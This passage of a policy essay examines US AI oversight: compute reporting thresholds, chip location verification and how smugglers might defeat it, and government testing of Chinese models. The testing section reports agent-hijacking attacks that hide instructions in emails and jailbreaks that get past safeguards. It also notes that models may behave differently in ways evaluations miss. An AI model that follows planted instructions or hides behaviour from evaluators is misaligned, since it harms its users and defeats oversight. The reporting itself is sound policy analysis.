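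It has since become harder to tell how large the biggest runs are. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 should have been more than six times the size of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Yet that September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Some people credited xAI with a run of 10^27 operations, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that claim dubious. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to measure it, and a reporting requirement would let the government find out which.

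### How closely compute tracks ability

Epoch AI estimated models' compute from their benchmark scores with an average error of 2.2-fold. That error is small when the models in its database differ in compute by factors of thousands, so compute is a fairly good guide to the general ability of models from the same period. However, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which do much of their computation after a user asks a question.

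Reasoning models have since become standard. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by six points a year. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute for the whole period since 2020, so larger training runs probably don't explain most of the acceleration.

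How dangerous a model is also depends on more than its general ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, points out that training compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. A model that anyone can download poses different risks from one of the same size that runs only on its developer's servers.

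### Getting more from a smaller run

A developer can reach frontier ability without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the model is in use.

Post-training has become especially important. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at cyber tasks and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement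 learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model built on a fairly small base can improve a lot before reaching it.

The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) largely by having it imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. For the first 95 per cent of pre-training, the smaller model learned only to match Muse Spark's recorded scores for the 256 most likely next tokens at each position. It thus benefited from all the compute used to train Muse Spark, but the formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves that compute out. A threshold could still catch Muse Spark's own training run.

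Another problem is that the law measures the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it afterwards. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold can match one above it if its user lets it work longer. The paper reproduces a chart in which performance on a reasoning test kept improving as compute rose 10,000-fold. But it also predicts that a GPT-4-level model would waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

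Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something like this limit when it gave GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

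A law could also count the compute used to run a model. The same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, making the law very hard to enforce.

### A first filter or a poor proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They proposed using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and supplementing it with capability tests. A paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker that same year argued that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it were likely to fail. The two sides overlap, however. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which defends thresholds, cites both papers for the point that compute can be a poor proxy.

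*Pitfalls* argues that how accurately a compute threshold must track risk depends on what the law requires of companies above it. A rule that stops a developer releasing a model needs a careful measure of risk. If the rule only makes the developer register, a mistake means that "certain companies will accidentally be required to do more paperwork". This is a good defence of Biden's reporting duty against the complaint that it would catch harmless models, since the paperwork would have been light. But it doesn't address the dangerous models that a threshold misses, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about those.

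*The California Report* says compute is practical to use because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders who run or monitor computing facilities may be able to check it. But the report concludes that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first screen. *Beyond Training*, published more than a year later, also accepts compute thresholds as a screen but says they don't govern what happens after training. Hooker's criticism is therefore still strong against laws that treat compute as a measure of danger, but weaker against a duty to report.

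A more basic problem is that the threshold has to move in opposite directions depending on which models it is meant to catch. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to catch only the newest frontier models has to rise at roughly that rate. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, in line with Amodei's guess about training costs, a threshold meant to catch every model with that ability has to fall at the same rate. Two thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of about 20 after one year and about 400 after two.

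Legislators who write a single compute threshold into law have to choose between warning of sudden advances and catching later models that reach the same capabilities with less compute. A rising threshold suits a reporting duty meant to give warning, but it misses those later models. A falling threshold would eventually cover thousands of ordinary models, so capability tests are a better way to find the later models that matter.

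### European and state triggers

The EU combines a compute threshold with judgements about individual models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

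*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as posing systemic risk. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, so it would have covered ESM3 without any judgment of the model's abilities. A lower threshold for one kind of model can thus cover some risky models that a general threshold misses.

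California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations and add a test of the developer's revenue ($500 million a year in California). The revenue test protects small companies but is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. Three months before California adopted its test, *The California Report* advised against generic thresholds based on the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws put their duties on developers alone, and that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state can cover a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities, as the European Commission can.

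The federal government went the other way in June 2026 and chose a classified benchmark of cyber capability, with no compute threshold.

### GLM-5.2 and Grok-3

GLM-5.2 is a model that a compute trigger misses and a capability trigger can catch. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists it at 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. To reach 10^26 operations, Z.ai would have had to train it on

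10^26 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) = about 417 trillion tokens,

more than nine times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. With 45 trillion tokens, GLM-5.2 would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and post-training would have had to use over eight times as much again to reach the threshold.

Yet CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. A capability trigger set at the level of Opus 4.6 would have covered GLM-5.2, but one set at the level of the best American models would not, because CAISI's full assessment found it "significantly less capable" than those models.

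Measured capability also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, but in the simulated attacks it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A capability threshold therefore has its own measurement error, and a developer whose model is near the threshold could dispute the result, just as it could dispute utilisation.

Grok-3, by contrast, was well above the American threshold at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, but it would almost certainly have fallen short of a trigger set at Opus 4.6's level, even if it was among the best models of its day. It came out a year before Opus 4.6, and AISI describes rapid advances in cyber capability in the period up to February 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, is a similar case for the EU threshold.

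| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Matches Opus 4.6 on cyber? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, before post-training | No, by 3% | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Far below 10^26 | Uncertain | No | Yes on CAISI's tests and AISI's short tasks |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |

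The compute threshold looks worse in this table than it would have to an official in late 2024. Grok-3 was then the largest known training run, and because nobody could test the model before it existed, a report would have been a reasonable precaution. Testing can also finish after a model's release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights.

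An American reporting requirement would not have applied to Z.ai, but an American lab could build a model the same way. If the lab stayed below 10^26 operations, California's frontier law would not require it to publish or report anything about the model before releasing the weights.

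## Engineering tests of chip location verification

Regulators have no independent way to count the operations in a company's training run, but they have a better chance of finding out where its chips are, because chips are physical objects and no signal travels faster than light. Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Its backers in Washington want to use it to catch smugglers, but it could also restore much of the list of large American clusters that the government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order.

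### Inspections and signed statements

The simplest method is to send an inspector to read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a company has secretly moved a tenth of its chips, the probability that a sample of 30 includes at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%.

Inspections work only if the company can't fake missing equipment. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of doing so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace real ones already shipped to China, and how one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the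 equipment runs. They also doubt that BIS could visit enough sites, even with the $450 million the administration has requested for the agency for 2027.

An inspector can instead direct a live video tour, giving unpredictable instructions so that the company can't substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. An export agency could also name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest American embassy. No agency does this yet, but it would disrupt a data centre very little, because staff already replace faulty chips. One American computing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

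The cheapest check is company attestation, in which the company running the chips signs a statement that it can account for all of them. The statement's reliability depends mostly on the company's reputation. A large American cloud company has a lot to lose by lying about its data centre in Malaysia, but a small reseller can close down and reopen under another name.

### How a timed reply limits distance

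The third method uses a "landmark", which is an ordinary server in a known place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out the basic design in 2024:

1. The landmark starts a clock and sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The chip sends back the signed number, and the landmark stops the clock.
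4. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
5. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

The number is new each time, so the owner can't replay an old reply. AI chips don't usually handle internet traffic, so another processor in the server carries the messages, but it has no copy of the key.

Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most

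(5 ÷ 2) × 300 = 750 km away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip could be in Malaysia or on Sumatra, but not in Shenzhen.

Light in optical fibre is slower, at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Using that figure would shrink the circle to 500 kilometres, but a smuggler could then use a faster radio or laser link to make a chip outside the circle appear to be inside it. The choice of speed can also determine whether an honest owner passes. In an example from IAPS, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thought that honest chips might fail the test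 more than half the time if it used the vacuum speed. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem.

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS found that a signal takes about as long to travel between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore recommends sending about 20 signals and using the fastest reply. It would flag a chip only if the readings stayed suspicious for hours or days.

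Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

### Tests on rented chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of the timed method for Nvidia's H100. Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide more detailed results in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented Nvidia chips as ordinary cloud customers and tested whether the chips were where the provider claimed.

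They first sent signals from a machine in Sofia to 30 public landmarks, but could place it only within 3,168 kilometres of one of them. That ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik. For a B200 chip, they instead had 169 volunteer-run probes around the world send signals to the machine. They discarded one probe's result because it was physically impossible. The others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

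The method placed an older V100 chip only within 270 kilometres of the claimed site because fewer probes were nearby. Accuracy therefore depends largely on how many landmarks the operator pays for. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million. The higher annual figure is about half a per cent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026.

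These tests show that the method can work when nobody is trying to defeat it. A smuggler would be.

### Relays, stolen keys and false delays

Suppose a smuggler keeps a chip in Shenzhen and puts an ordinary computer next to the landmark in Singapore to answer in its place. The computer can't sign the random number without the chip's key, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 17 milliseconds for the signature. The relay therefore doesn't make the chip appear any closer to the landmark.

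A smuggler who copied a chip's key could fake the chip's location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand a skilled attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Such an attacker might extract the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. Each chip has its own key, so this would be slow for a smuggler with thousands of chips, unless they found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

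Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without a key, using tiny differences left by manufacturing. In their test, the parts of a chip all try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they do so forms a fingerprint. They ran the test 480 times on 24 rented H200s. One run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent. With so few chips, the second result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in one check of 100,000 chips. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature.

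Speed is a bigger problem, because each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to produce. A smuggler who made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. A round trip by fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, so the smuggler could move the chip to Shenzhen without delaying the reply. Tee and Happel recognise this danger in general terms. Alpay and Alpay also use a fingerprint to guard against relays, but they measured it separately from the network delays. A computer near the landmark could answer the timing test while the real chip supplied its fingerprint from somewhere else.

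An attacker can add delay more easily than steal a key. IAPS cites a study in which attackers used delays to shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping notice. This matters if regulators want to know exactly where a chip is, but much less if they set a time limit and investigate every chip that misses it, because delay then only attracts attention. Leasing a private fibre line can make a distant chip look closer than normal internet traffic would allow, but it can't beat a limit based on the speed of light. An attacker could also hack the landmarks. In another study IAPS cites, controlling a third of them shifted the apparent location by about 700 kilometres.

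A smuggler can also leave the chip offline or block the signals. The landmarks would then get no reply, so officials need a register of the chips that should be replying. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop replying each year for innocent reasons, so several thousand missing replies would be hard to explain. But the register would not help while chips were still in transit or in a warehouse, when a smuggler might prefer to move them.

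### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia had built its own version of location verification by late 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional update that uses signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in. That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which it presented mainly as a way for customers to monitor the performance and health of their chips.

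On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It is creating a post for a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

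Nvidia's announcement gave no figures for the tool's accuracy or its resistance to cheating. The requirement doesn't cover American neoclouds or foreign buyers that aren't cloud companies. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would promise to use the tool if that helped customers get chips approved. He also worried that the growing number of checks would slow business with honest buyers.

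### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. By July, a draft published by the House Rules Committee listed inspections, company certifications and timed signals as options for verification.

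The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga and John Moolenaar both presented the bill as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. It would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

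Huizenga offered a longer version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. As set out by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of the following, or another method that the department found reliable:

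- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular attestations by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or by another body the department trusts
- timed signals from a trusted landmark

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and make companies report chips that fail a check. It would have to study whether countries that accept the checks could get more chips under looser rules. This part of the idea should appeal to chip sellers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let the United States ship more chips to partly trusted countries.

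The department could waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at an undue disadvantage and existing export powers had failed to deal with foreign competition. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to support the decision.

By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the Act to the final defence bill. If the text resembles the June version, the Commerce Department could comply with its location verification requirement through inspections and attestations alone, without any chip having to respond to a timed signal.

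### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about tracking in technical discussions, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about Foster's claim.

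Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's later decision to make customers use Fleet Intelligence is much better evidence, because a company doesn't impose a tool on its customers if it thinks the tool can't work. Technical opinion was also fairly favourable before then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of timed location checks as high, though it expected them to take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald now think that about a year is enough.

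The association has a stronger argument when it calls location verification "untested". The published experiments involve a few dozen chips and no real smugglers. A landmark network that worked well in Europe might raise many false alarms in South-East Asia, where routes are different, and honest customers would face the investigations. That is a reason to test the system on high-risk shipments first, but not a strong reason to reject an Act that lets the Commerce Department use inspections where signals don't work.

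### China's complaint about back doors

Chinese officials object to location checks for a different reason, which is concern about back doors, meaning hidden ways for the United States to access the chips. China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained any, and Nvidia denied it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts think location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security.

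A chip that signs a random number sent by a landmark server reveals its identity and roughly how far it is from the server. This does not let the server read the customer's data or switch the chip off.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and claims that the Act prohibits back doors and kill switches. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or anything that seriously weakens a chip's cybersecurity. The text doesn't forbid the department from requiring them.

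Chinese buyers also have some reason to worry that stricter controls could follow. IAPS discussed disabling or slowing chips whose location regulators can't confirm, and the later implementation plan suggests the same once the system has proved accurate. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. If China's government expects American chips to have such controls, it has one more reason to favour Huawei.

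### The same system inside the United States

The Act's requirements would apply to a chip only once it goes abroad. The June text also states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to apply them to chips in the United States.

The technology has no such limit. A landmark in Dallas could time a reply from a nearby data centre as easily as one in Singapore could. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might use location verification to find large groups of chips, and gave the cluster threshold in Biden's order as an example. But the signals would answer only some of the questions that a domestic regulator might ask:

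| What officials might want to know | What timed signals show | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An area tens to hundreds of kilometres across | Enough landmarks nearby |
| How many there are | The number that reply | A register of all chips sold |
| Who owns them | Nothing | Owners' names, updated after each resale |
| Who is renting them | Nothing | Customer records |
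| Whether they form one cluster | Nothing | Details of the network |
| How large a training run is | Nothing | Usage records |
| What the model can do | Nothing | Tests of the model |

If a register showed 100,000 H100s near Dallas, officials would know that the owner could complete about a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. The register would not show whether the owner was doing that or using every chip to answer customers' questions, or whether the chips were in several unconnected data centres.

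Officials would need records from inside the data centre to learn about training. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tamper-resistant evidence of what a cluster has been used for, which a checker could compare with the owner's declarations. That method doesn't find undeclared clusters, so a chip register would complement it.

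Turning an export system into domestic oversight would therefore take several new laws or rules. Congress would probably have to extend the checks to chips sold and kept in the United States. Owners would have to register their chips, report resales and let the landmarks' signals through their firewalls. These steps would recreate the part of Biden's reporting duty that covered computing clusters, and add a way to verify the reports. Covering training runs as well would require a further duty to hand over usage records and a threshold for which runs must be reported.

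Some people would like a system like this. Foster's proposed operating licences go well beyond Biden's order, and Newsroom America's account mentions no exemption for American data centres. Avellar and Grunewald, who write mainly about smuggling, also hope that export checks will serve as a trial for future international agreements on AI safety.

Opponents of Biden's order have obvious reasons to fear a national chip register and operating licences. The register would be a richer target for spies than a handful of company reports, and a licence is the kind of permission that Cathy McMorris Rodgers predicted would follow from reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would let a regulator both learn their location and act on it. IAPS itself asks what safeguards would stop governments from using location data to violate civil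 liberties.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private design, in which a chip measures its own distance from landmarks and proves only that it is in a permitted location. An American owner could show that its chips were still in the country without revealing the site. This would satisfy people worried about smuggling but not those who want domestic oversight, because the government couldn't use the proofs to build a list of large clusters.

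China hawks have their own reason to want location checks on chips inside the United States. A smuggler can pose as an ordinary American customer, buy chips in California and ship them abroad without declaring them. If an Act covered only declared exports, nobody would be required to notice that those chips were gone. Regularly checking that chips sold in the United States are still there would close this route without requiring information about anyone's models.

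## Federal model testing justified by national security

Officials can track every chip in the country without learning anything about the models that run on them. The Trump administration has tested models to learn about them, while opposing nearly every legal duty on the companies that build them. Its testing programme is therefore good evidence of the kind of domestic oversight that an administration hostile to regulation will accept.

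The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave much of this work to CAISI, which the Commerce Department had renamed from the AI Safety Institute the month before. Under the plan, CAISI has to assess what American and adversaries' AI systems can do, how widely people use foreign ones, and who is ahead internationally. It also has to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research.

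### Grading Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

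Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is an awkward way to introduce a neutral measurement. CAISI's later reports are easier to trust because they were less flattering to American companies. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

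The V4-Pro report also estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, V4-Pro looked level with American models about two months old. CAISI committed itself to its own list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the list included tests that developers could not have trained on. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
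|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such scores, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and each 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were higher by a factor of

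10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = about 14.

On a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

A single ability score obscures differences between subjects. V4-Pro was almost level with the American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and giving most of the weight to science would have produced a shorter lag. It also estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, half CAISI's figure. Either estimate is politically useful, since an administration that wants to show that export controls work would prefer eight months and one that wants to justify deregulation would prefer four.

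CAISI's two summer reports on Chinese models focused more on the models' risks than on how they ranked. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, a great improvement on DeepSeek's results. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but when no malicious purpose was stated, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, although CAISI measured the answers' detail, not their accuracy.

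In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never gained full control of the target software in 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In ten attempts at the simulated company network that GLM-5.2 had failed to get through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average but completed all 32 steps once, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders were watching the network, so the result shows a threat to small, badly protected firms more than to banks.

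These comparisons probably understate how useful the Chinese models are to a criminal. CAISI tested American models after their developers had switched off some of the safeguards, and the public can't get those versions, but anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may also behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A model with a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could pass every benchmark described here.

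### What American developers let CAISI see

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, under President Biden. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Trump administration kept those agreements but renegotiated the terms to fit its own priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. In June, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join them, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

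The agreements let the government test models before and after release. In its May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model could do if misused. Specialists from other agencies take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects.

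Biden's reporting duty would have given officials only the results of a company's own tests, whereas CAISI gets the model and can run its own tests. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation had hoped Trump would end the government's private dealings with developers, but they have expanded. The administration evidently has no general objection to the government knowing what American models can do. Unlike the reporting duty, the agreements are voluntary, and companies can leave them.

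### From Mythos to the June order

In spring 2026, news that models could find and exploit software flaws at scale pushed the White House to do more. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* gives the debate over Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a likely reason. CAISI's scores show why Mythos alarmed people. On a benchmark of exploits for the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points, compared with 38 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2.

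In May, the administration withdrew an AI executive order that Trump was about to sign, after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing as mandatory and says that the White House argued about the order for weeks. If that is right, some people in the administration were willing to go well beyond Biden's reporting duty but lost the argument.

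Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed without ceremony on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days and made it voluntary. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then gives officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides which models exceed the threshold. Within the same 60 days, officials must also design a framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

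The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later, giving the partners time to repair their systems before criminals have the same tool. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Some commentators thought the Treasury an odd choice, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

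Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws. Later that month, BIS used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the substantial machinery it creates.

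### The framework nobody has published

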